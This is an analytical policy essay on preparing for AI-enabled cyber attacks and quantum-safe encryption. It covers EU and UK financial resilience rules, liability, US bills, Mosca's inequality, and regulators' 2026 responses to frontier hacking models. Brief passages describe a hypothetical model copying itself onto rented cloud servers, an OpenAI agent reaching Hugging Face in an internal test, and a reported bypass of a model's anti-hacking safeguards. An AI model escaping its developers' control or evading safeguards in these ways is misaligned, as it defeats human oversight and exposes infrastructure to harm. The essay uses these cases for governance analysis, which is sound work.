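The European rules have larger penalties. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. For the most capable models, signatories promise to define risk levels, report to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine these developers from 2 August 2026. It isn't due to have its own capacity to evaluate models until 2027, so until then it has to rely heavily on tests that developers run or commission. A developer could meet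 the reporting requirements with tests that use few tokens and make only a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities.

The size of the penalty matters most when preparation means delay. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose $100 million by postponing a release for a month. A single $1 million fine wouldn't be enough to make it wait, even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company had more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. Reputational damage could make the smaller fine more effective than this comparison suggests, but only if outsiders learn of the violation.

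Governments can also meet requirements on paper without being prepared in practice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based organisation with international contributors, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Because the assessment relied on public information, it may underrate governments that keep some of their capacity secret and overrate those whose agencies exist mainly in strategy papers.

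### Resilience rules and stress tests

Financial regulators can already demand preparation without proving that a particular model is dangerous, which gives them an advantage over AI regulators. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can supplement these rules with direct requests, as the European Central Bank did in a letter to banks in July 2026.

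DORA also requires selected firms to undergo attack tests on live systems, normally at least every three years. An unprepared firm would find these tests much harder to pass than a questionnaire. But if the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold between tests three years apart. A bank's last test result could still be valid even though the test simulated attackers far weaker than those the bank now faces. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, but these take up the time of specialists who would otherwise be fixing the flaws.

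A bank cannot patch software that its supplier hasn't repaired. In November 2025, European authorities brought 19 technology suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, under direct oversight by designating them as critical under DORA. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The problem remains, and *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls in December for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies.

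Britain has a comparable regime for critical third parties, but it is of little use until the finance ministry decides which companies to include. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the ministry in April for failing to commit to including major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year.

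British regulators have preferred to apply existing duties. *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported in May that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were telling financial firms to strengthen their defences but did not want to regulate the sector's use of AI because the technology was changing so fast. In November the regulators published AI security practices, which Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes as non-binding. They also opened a consultation on wider cyber guidance, which runs until 26 February 2027 and adds no new rules. Guidance can change faster than law and gives supervisors a standard to cite when they enforce the general duties, but a firm that wants to do the minimum can treat it as optional.

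The Bank of England's main new tool is a stress test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank used its November *Financial Stability Report* to announce a frontier AI scenario for the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. The scenario will test how firms and the wider sector would respond to an AI-related disruption and restore services. Firms appear to take the danger seriously. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

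This kind of test differs from the better-known one for bank capital. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes the series as exploratory. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, and they can decline. In the 2024 round, firms modelled hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. A firm can therefore do well by describing a recovery it has never tried. As a safeguard, participants work from a common scenario. Ayobami notes that American banks designed their own stress scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the Federal Reserve later supplied standard ones, which made it harder for a bank to choose a shock it could easily survive.

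Earlier rounds did lead to changes. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its tolerance for disruption to payments after the 2022 test, which involved faulty data in a retail payment system. The 2024 test found that firms needed to better understand when to disconnect from shared infrastructure, since disconnecting could protect one bank but cut its customers off from everyone else.

The results may come late, however. The 2026 test began in April, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test follows the same calendar, findings on frontier AI will appear in summer 2028. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about ninefold in the 15 months between the start of the test and publication. Participants will learn from the exercise sooner, but firms outside that year's rotation may have to wait for the published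 findings.

Other exercises can fill part of the gap. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to probe a firm's defences. The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. Such exercises test the authorities as well as the firms. Mengesha and colleagues describe a broader British example, the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, a team looked for weaknesses in its conclusions.

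### Liability

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it. In theory, this gives a developer that expects to pay for attacks a reason to prevent them, without requiring a regulator to know which safeguards are best. An insurer that will have to cover the claims may also inspect the developer's precautions in advance.

Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent harm when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy, and insurers have no claims history to help them price a risk that has never materialised.

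Victims also need to show what caused their loss. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and a developer can argue that a bank should have patched its software. A company can also prepare only on paper, by keeping records to show in a lawsuit that it followed common industry practice, even if the whole industry was unprepared.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly eases the burden on victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker can be liable for defects even without negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data, but not a company's business losses. A bank whose payments stop for a week would need to rely on its contracts or on other law.

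### Powers to block, and the bills before Congress

An authority with the power to stop a model can act before anyone is harmed if it learns about the model in time. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and, if necessary, require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This works best for a model that runs on the provider's own computers. Recalling an open-weight model removes it from official sites but not from the machines of people who have already downloaded it.

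Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government test whether its powers would work by imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today. It can then ask who would detect the model, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to get the computers shut down. If a ministry can't name the agency or the legal power, it has found a gap, and the exercise costs almost nothing. Even where the legal power exists, the government is prepared only on paper if it has no trained staff or agreed procedure for using it.

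Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could remain in force.

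Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on the evaluations and on the regulator's willingness to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This sets a clear point for a check, and denying approval is a much heavier penalty than a fine. But a check tied to release can miss earlier events, such as the internal test in which OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face.

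The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to dealing with that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe models before release and check whether the safeguards described in company documents exist in practice. Evaluators permanently assigned to one company could become too sympathetic to it, as has happened in other industries. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

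Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in the length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate for hacking, November 2025) | 2.3 | about 5 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate for hacking, February 2026) | 3.8 | about 14 times |
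| 3.6 months (METR's estimate for software, November 2026) | 5 | 32 times |

These figures assume that the trends continue, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater harm. Still, AISI estimated that open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in four to seven months, which is less than half of 18 months. A model that evaluators would have wanted to stop could appear, and a freely available equivalent could follow, before the evaluators had started work.

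A new regulator needs time to hire experts and write rules, and a rushed start could leave it with powers it can't use well. But some measures could start sooner. California already requires developers to report incidents, so a requirement to send the same reports to the federal government could take effect within weeks. Congress could also pay for recruitment and secure testing facilities before the powers that depend on them come into force.

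## Quantum-safe encryption as a test of preparing early

Users of encryption have had decades of warning about quantum computers. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large one could break the codes that now protect most internet traffic, and a standard for quantum-safe encryption has existed since August 2024. If banks and governments are still late in adopting it, a lack of warning is not the main reason.

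### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Related methods produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. RSA, the best-known system, is secure because ordinary computers cannot find the prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer find them. *Quantum Computing in Finance* (Zafar, 2025) explains that the algorithm also threatens elliptic-curve encryption, the other common kind. Ciphers in which both sides already share a key are less vulnerable.

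A small quantum computer is no use for breaking encryption, because one with half the necessary capacity cannot finish the calculation and so does not recover half the key. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, also make frequent errors, and correcting them takes many extra qubits. Zafar mentions machines with about 1,000 qubits and an estimate that a reliable one may need up to a million. That is about ten doublings, but this is a crude measure because better error correction or a better algorithm would lower the requirement.

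Anything that must stay secret is at risk before a computer that can break its encryption exists, because attackers can store messages until then, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting such material.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST (2024), published its first three finished post-quantum standards in August 2024 and encouraged administrators to start switching as soon as possible. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

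Switching to quantum-safe encryption is much harder than installing a patch. Slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST list a signature of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 for a common version of RSA. The larger size can be a problem for old devices and for systems that expect short messages. Before they can switch, firms also have to find the encryption they use. It is in databases, messaging systems and old programs that nobody has looked at for years, and much of it belongs to suppliers.

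### Mosca's inequality for a bank

Under Mosca's inequality, encrypted data is at risk if the time it must stay secret (x) plus the time needed to migrate to quantum-safe encryption (y) exceeds the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption (z). Published figures give rough values for all three.

The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association for exchanges and clearing houses, reports in *Regulatory Signals and Industry Perspectives on Quantum Computing Preparedness* (2026) that these firms keep sensitive data "for decades". It also reports that most of its members expect a code-breaking quantum computer in five to ten years or more. If a bank keeps data as long as an exchange does, x is at least 20 years, although not everything a bank stores has to stay secret for that long.

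The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) suggests that the financial sector finish the transition by 2035 and deal with its most critical systems in 2030–32. That puts y at about nine years for all systems and up to six for the critical ones, counted from the roadmap's publication in January 2026.

| What the bank protects | x | y | Computer in 5 years | Computer in 10 years | Computer in 15 years |
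|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live payments, critical systems | 0 | 6 | 1 year late | 4 years to spare | 9 years to spare |
| Live payments, all systems | 0 | 9 | 4 years late | 1 year to spare | 6 years to spare |
| Customer records, critical systems | 20 | 6 | 21 years late | 16 years late | 11 years late |
| Customer records, all systems | 20 | 9 | 24 years late | 19 years late | 14 years late |

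Live payments have an x of zero because a forged payment order does harm only when the bank acts on it, so the bank can protect them by switching before the quantum computer exists. No schedule is fast enough for customer records. If the computer is ten years away and the records must stay secret for 20 years, the bank would have had to finish switching in 2016, eight years before the standards came out.

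The bank can still limit the damage by switching in 2030 instead of 2035, which gives attackers five fewer years of traffic to copy and decrypt later. Under the inequality, every message also counts as a loss, but an attacker has to intercept a message, store it for years and think it worth decrypting. An attacker in 2036 may have no interest in a payment for a hospital visit in 2027, but might still want a diplomat's bank details.

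A NIST interviewee reasoned in much the same way in AIwire's *NIST Q&A* (2024), citing estimates that such a computer was 10 to 15 years away. The interviewee said nobody knew for certain, and added that the problem needed solving 10 to 15 years in advance. On those figures, work needed to start in 2024.

### Official dates and who has to meet them

Most of the published dates fall between 2030 and 2035, but few of them bind a bank.

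| Timetable | Dates | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| G7 roadmap for finance | Critical systems 2030–32, the rest by 2035 | Nobody |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Most important federal systems: new key agreement by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| Same order, government contractors | End of 2030 | Nobody until a rule is made |
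| US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from 1 January 2027 | Agencies that run these systems and, through contracts, their suppliers |
| UK's NCSC | Inventory and plan by 2028, priority upgrades by 2031, everything by 2035 | Nobody directly |

The G7 group says its roadmap "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". It also says 2035 is generally consistent with expert opinion on when a code-breaking quantum computer might appear. If the experts are right, a sector that finishes in 2035 would have little or no margin, so the earlier dates for critical systems matter.

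American policy has moved faster. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the previous target for federal systems. The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets earlier deadlines for the most important ones. The deadline for key agreement comes a year before the one for signatures, which suits the threat because attackers can store encrypted messages now to decrypt later, but cannot forge signatures until they have a capable quantum computer.

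Some reports overstate the order by saying it moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The budget office issued its instructions to agencies two days after the order, in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). MeriTalk reports that agencies had 120 days to submit plans and must remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* describes a five-phase schedule that runs to 2035.

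The order binds agencies only as far as Congress provides the money, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. Contractors will have to comply only after a rule-making process, which starts with a proposed rule due by 19 December 2026. The order offers operators of critical infrastructure, including private banks, help with planning but sets no deadline for them.

NIST's transition report could have more influence on private firms than the order, because software suppliers around the world follow NIST's standards. Under the 2024 draft, NIST would discourage the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Regenscheid's slides. In October, NIST published the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which it presents partly as support for the June order. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government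 Initiatives by Country and Region* lists dates of 2030 for Australia and 2031 to 2035 for Canada.

British and European banks face mostly indirect pressure to adopt quantum-safe encryption. Zafar found no enforceable post-quantum standards in the UK's main financial services law or in DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance. *Quantum Computing in Financial Services*, by the law firm CMS, argues that existing duties still apply. British outsourcing rules require banks to oversee suppliers that support important services, and technical standards under DORA call for flexibility in responding to new cryptographic threats. In the firm's view, a bank that has never asked its suppliers about quantum-safe encryption would struggle to show that it meets these duties. Supervisors therefore have grounds to question such a bank, but the duties set no deadline for switching.

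### "Proportionate to a long-term, not imminent, risk"

The exchanges' survey shows how firms respond to such deadlines, though the WFE calls it preliminary and does not say how many members answered. Members ranked the risks of generative AI as far more urgent than quantum risk, and many hesitated to commit resources until timelines were clearer or standards more stable. A minority had begun assessing their quantum risk, a few were considering an inventory of their encryption, and full-scale migration had not started. The paper describes resourcing as "proportionate to a long-term, not imminent, risk" and suggests that some regulatory pressure may be premature.

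There is a good case for waiting. An exchange with one security team can prevent more harm this year by defending against AI-assisted attacks than by replacing encryption that still works. Replacing it will also likely be cheaper later, once suppliers have built the new algorithms into their products. The members also worried about adopting an algorithm that might later be withdrawn, as has happened to earlier candidates.

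But the exchanges measured proportionality by how far away the danger is, and left out how long the response takes. If the danger is five to ten years away and migration takes nine, there is at most one year to spare. Some respondents expected the danger to take more than ten years to arrive, and an exchange may be able to switch faster than the sector as a whole. Even so, the members' own expectations do not support waiting for clearer ones.

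GFMA's *Quantum Migration* (2025), from a global association of financial trade bodies, makes a similar forecast, putting the danger five to ten years away, but says banks need to have their planning largely complete within two to three years. The two associations disagree about how much of the remaining time the work will take. Neither is asking for binding deadlines. GFMA wants supervisors to raise the subject in inspections, questionnaires and resilience tests instead of writing new rules.

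A delay that is harmless for one firm can also be harmful when every firm delays. Suppose 1,000 firms each need a year of work from specialists who can serve 200 firms a year. A firm that starts two years before the danger arrives has a year to spare, but if all 1,000 start then, only 400 finish in time. For the last firms to be ready, the first would have to start five years ahead. No individual firm has a reason to go first, and each is correct that its own project takes only a year.

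Encryption adds another difficulty, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If a firm deals equally with all others, switching protects about a tenth of its connections when a tenth of firms have switched, and about nine-tenths, for the same money, when nine-tenths have. Firms would therefore like to switch late, and suppliers who see no demand have little reason to hurry. Large suppliers can end this waiting, because one cloud company's upgrade covers thousands of customers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google has set itself a target of 2029. A binding date for the whole sector would also end the waiting, while a non-binding date helps only if firms expect each other to keep to it.

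Making an inventory avoids most of these problems, because it needs no cooperation from counterparties and doesn't depend on which algorithm becomes standard. It is also the slow first step in every official plan. By the exchanges' reasoning, it was worth starting in 2025.

### An attack on the new mathematics

All these timetables assumed that the danger would come from larger quantum computers and that the new standards would remain secure. In one week at the end of 2026, AI research put both assumptions in doubt.

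On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on problems that are hard to solve, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys small, and Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits that pattern.

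The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. In a simplified comparison, doubling the problem size n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup> for an attack that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, but only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup> for one that takes n<sup>log<sub>2</sub> n</sup> steps.

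The real algorithm has enormous overhead, which makes it useless at present. A panel of cryptographers received the work two weeks before publication and concluded, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by combining more lattice components, so the improvement for growing n doesn't directly imply a weakness in them.

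CIRG nonetheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. The panel also mentions separate recent work, based on an OpenAI result, that slightly speeds up attacks using ordinary computers on structured lattices.

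Despite the new attack, the panel advises exchanges not to wait any longer for stable standards, because a quantum computer far smaller than the attack requires could break the encryption now in use. It recommends the strongest version of the standards that each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace an algorithm.

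NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It still told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their adoption of the standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said that existing projections urgently needed to be re-evaluated because AI is improving the tools of analysis so quickly.

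### A warning about encryption already in use

In a separate warning on 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to quantum-safe encryption.

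Matishak and Martin reported that it was unclear at first whether this referred to Anthropic's lattice work, because the NSA had spoken of several companies and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. A later article in The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), reports that Britain's NCSC describes the undisclosed discoveries as separate from Anthropic's work. The lattice results are public, affect the new encryption and have no practical use yet, whereas the undisclosed discoveries affect systems that people rely on today, and outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

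In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that commonly secure websites and sign software. The guidance does not describe any of these methods as weakened, and the government had never approved them for these networks, so this is not a list of what the AI companies broke. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

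*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the call. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, gave a more qualified message, telling organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to move faster but recommending a "measured approach" for most users.

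Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises officials for not saying which encryption is affected, and warns that panic is an expensive way to make a major upgrade. A bank with limited staff cannot decide which systems to fix first if it doesn't know which are weak. Officials have the usual reason for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed, but they would have to keep this secret much longer, because changing encryption takes years while a patch may take two weeks.

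### What this does to the timetable

A planner who watched only the size of quantum computers would have had no warning of either event. A bank that needs nine years to switch its payment systems and expects a quantum computer in ten has one year to spare. If a mathematical discovery brings the danger forward by three years, the bank will finish two years late, even though nobody has built a larger machine. The agencies mentioned the AI discoveries "alongside" the concerns about quantum computing, so exploiting those discoveries may not require a quantum computer.

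The length of the response has also become less certain, because a bank may have to switch encryption a second time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that, and a second switch would take nine years in a system built like today's but two years in a system designed for quick changes. Designing for quick changes would then cut the expected extra work from 1.8 years to about five months. The WFE points out that this design costs more at the start, and before 30 November it was easy to see
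 it as a luxury.

The G7 group said that its dates might change with the risk. But if a deadline moves forward, a bank can shorten a nine-year project to six years only if it has already done the inventory and has contracts that oblige its suppliers to move. The critical-systems dates of 2030–32 now look like the more prudent target for any system that carries long-lived secrets. It would be premature to say that 2035 is too late for everything else, because only a small group knows what the AI companies found.

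### Y2K, when everyone knew the date

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, shows what firms do when the date is certain. Many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. US bank regulators told banks to have their essential systems tested and largely in service by 30 June 1999. American securities firms ran joint tests that spring, which also showed whether their systems worked with each other's.

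The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion. Both figures are rough, and part of the money bought new computers that firms would have needed soon anyway.

Very little went wrong on the day. The United States lost some of its spy-satellite data for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome. Power, telephones and payments kept working almost everywhere.

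People have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare had few problems, and concluded that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that its suppliers had already fixed for everyone. The bug had already caused failures by 1997, when a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Both sides may be partly right, since a failure in a payment network, unlike one in an office printer, would have spread to thousands of firms.

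Waiting to fix systems until they break is a much worse policy for encryption than for the Y2K bug, because no repair can make a copied message secret again. The outcome will also be harder to see. By mid-January 2000, anyone could check that the banks were open, but a government that builds a code-breaking quantum computer will probably keep it secret, and the people whose old messages it reads may never find out.

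## What authorities did after the line was crossed in 2026

Banks knew exactly when the Y2K bug would take effect and have had decades of notice about quantum computers. But the capability already existed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and supervisors had to decide what to ask of banks while other developers were catching up.

### Counting the days

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
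|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its test results |
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 on general release |
| 30 April | 23 | Australia's prudential supervisor writes to the firms it oversees |
| 15 May | 38 | British authorities issue a joint statement |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
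| 12 June | 66 | The US government bars foreigners from both models |
| 1 July | 85 | The US government lifts the ban |
| 7 July | 91 | The European Central Bank (ECB) writes to bank chiefs |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes the parameters of GLM-5.3 |
| 31 October | 207 | Euro-area banks' plans are due |

For 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5, only chosen defenders could use a model of roughly this level. Crisanto and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits, and OpenAI had given it safeguards against misuse. Still, the British statement came 22 days after GPT-5.5's release, and the ECB's letter came 75 days after.

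Open-weight models took longer. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, which gives a window from 7 August to 7 November when counted from 7 April. The banks' plans were due a week before the end of that window. By then, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, and its parameters had been public for about 64 days. It still trailed the newest closed models, which had also improved.

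The ECB chose its date before AISI published that estimate on 17 July. At the older lag of six to ten months, a comparable open-weight model would not have appeared before October. The deadline was also for a written plan, and the ECB told banks to start work at once. But a bank that finished its plan before starting the work would have started two months late.

### What supervisors asked for

Financial supervisors had no power over AI developers, so they addressed the banks. All five authorities or groups of authorities in the table below relied on existing powers and duties.

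| Jurisdiction | First formal steps | Footing | Published deadline for firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Letters on days 23 and 31 | Existing duties of supervised and licensed firms | None reported |
| United States | Federal Reserve speech on day 24, testimony on day 58 | Ordinary supervision | None reported |
| United Kingdom | Joint statement on day 38 | Existing operational resilience rules | None |
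| Hong Kong | Circular in June, between days 55 and 84 | Supervisory guidance | None reported |
| Euro area | ECB letter on day 91 | DORA | Action plan by 31 October |

The ECB was the slowest of the five authorities to put its request in writing, and the only one known to have set a deadline for banks to submit something.

In Britain, the first warning came informally in April, when Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, spoke of major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on the FCA website. They judged that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster and more cheaply. They wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to set strategy,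 and firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". They also wanted firms to manage flaws in suppliers' and open-source software, limit what an intruder could reach, recover quickly, and check whether their insurance was suitable.

The authorities added in a footnote that they did not intend "to introduce new expectations". This let them publish quickly, without a consultation. It also means that a supervisor who wants to penalise a firm must rely on the older rules, which were written for slower attackers. In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs, issued more specific voluntary guidance. The group expected the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

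Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executive of every large bank the ECB supervises directly. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, said each bank had to assess the new threat and submit an action plan with concrete measures, named responsibilities, resources and dates. In the short term, banks were to protect internet-facing systems, install patches faster, improve their monitoring and check that suppliers were ready for more fixes. Over the longer term, they were to replace outdated systems, divide their networks so that intruders could not move freely through them, and rehearse recovery from attacks that use unknown flaws.

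A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* calls the letter a "material escalation" of what the ECB expects. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, notes that the letter also covered the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and might preview what American regulators would later demand.

Buch set no maximum number of days for installing a critical patch. Banks propose their own measures and tolerances, then discuss the plans with their supervisors. This suits banks with very different systems, but it makes their plans hard to compare, and a bank could write a thorough plan that still allows slow patching.

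Buch also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that bank staff could work on the defences instead. This left supervisors without some of their regular data while the threat was changing fastest, but it was probably sensible, since the same specialists would have had to complete the questionnaire and fix the flaws.

Australian regulators acted early, mostly through persuasion. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, warned on 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. The securities regulator, ASIC, wrote to licensed firms on 8 May about strengthening basic defences. The two then held industry roundtables and published a checklist for boards in August. APRA also encouraged firms with early access to advanced models to share what they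 learned with their competitors.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their controls on the assumption that AI already allows attacks at machine speed and scale. Banks that assume this can act without first establishing what each model can do. The authority also set up a task force to share threat intelligence and began developing a new way to test how banks respond and recover.

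In the United States, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for regular contact with banks of all sizes and a review of regulatory approaches. She told Congress on 4 June that advanced models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banking. Crisanto and colleagues also describe a White House executive order that creates a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate finding, checking and patching flaws across critical infrastructure. The order favours cooperation with AI companies and does not require them to get a licence before releasing a model.

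### Nineteen days of export controls

On 12 June, the US government stopped the use of two Anthropic models without a licensing law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, with safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, was available only to selected defenders. Officials were concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that could let users search for software flaws.

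The Commerce Department's order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", so it applied to both a French engineer working in California and a bank in Frankfurt. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

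*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. Crisanto and colleagues describe the cut-off as applying only to foreign users, as the government had demanded, but it initially applied to all users. The company suggested that the order might rest on a misunderstanding about the security flaws. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

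The government relaxed the ban in two stages. First, the Commerce Secretary let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure companies, use Mythos 5. Anthropic then added a safeguard aimed at the weakness, and by 1 July the government had lifted the controls.

The emergency order took effect three days after the release, while the bills before Congress would need many months to create a comparable power. It led a developer that had been willing to release the model to add a new safeguard within 19 days. But the order was poorly targeted. The reported weakness was in Fable 5, but the ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws. It left GPT-5.5 on general release, and it could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

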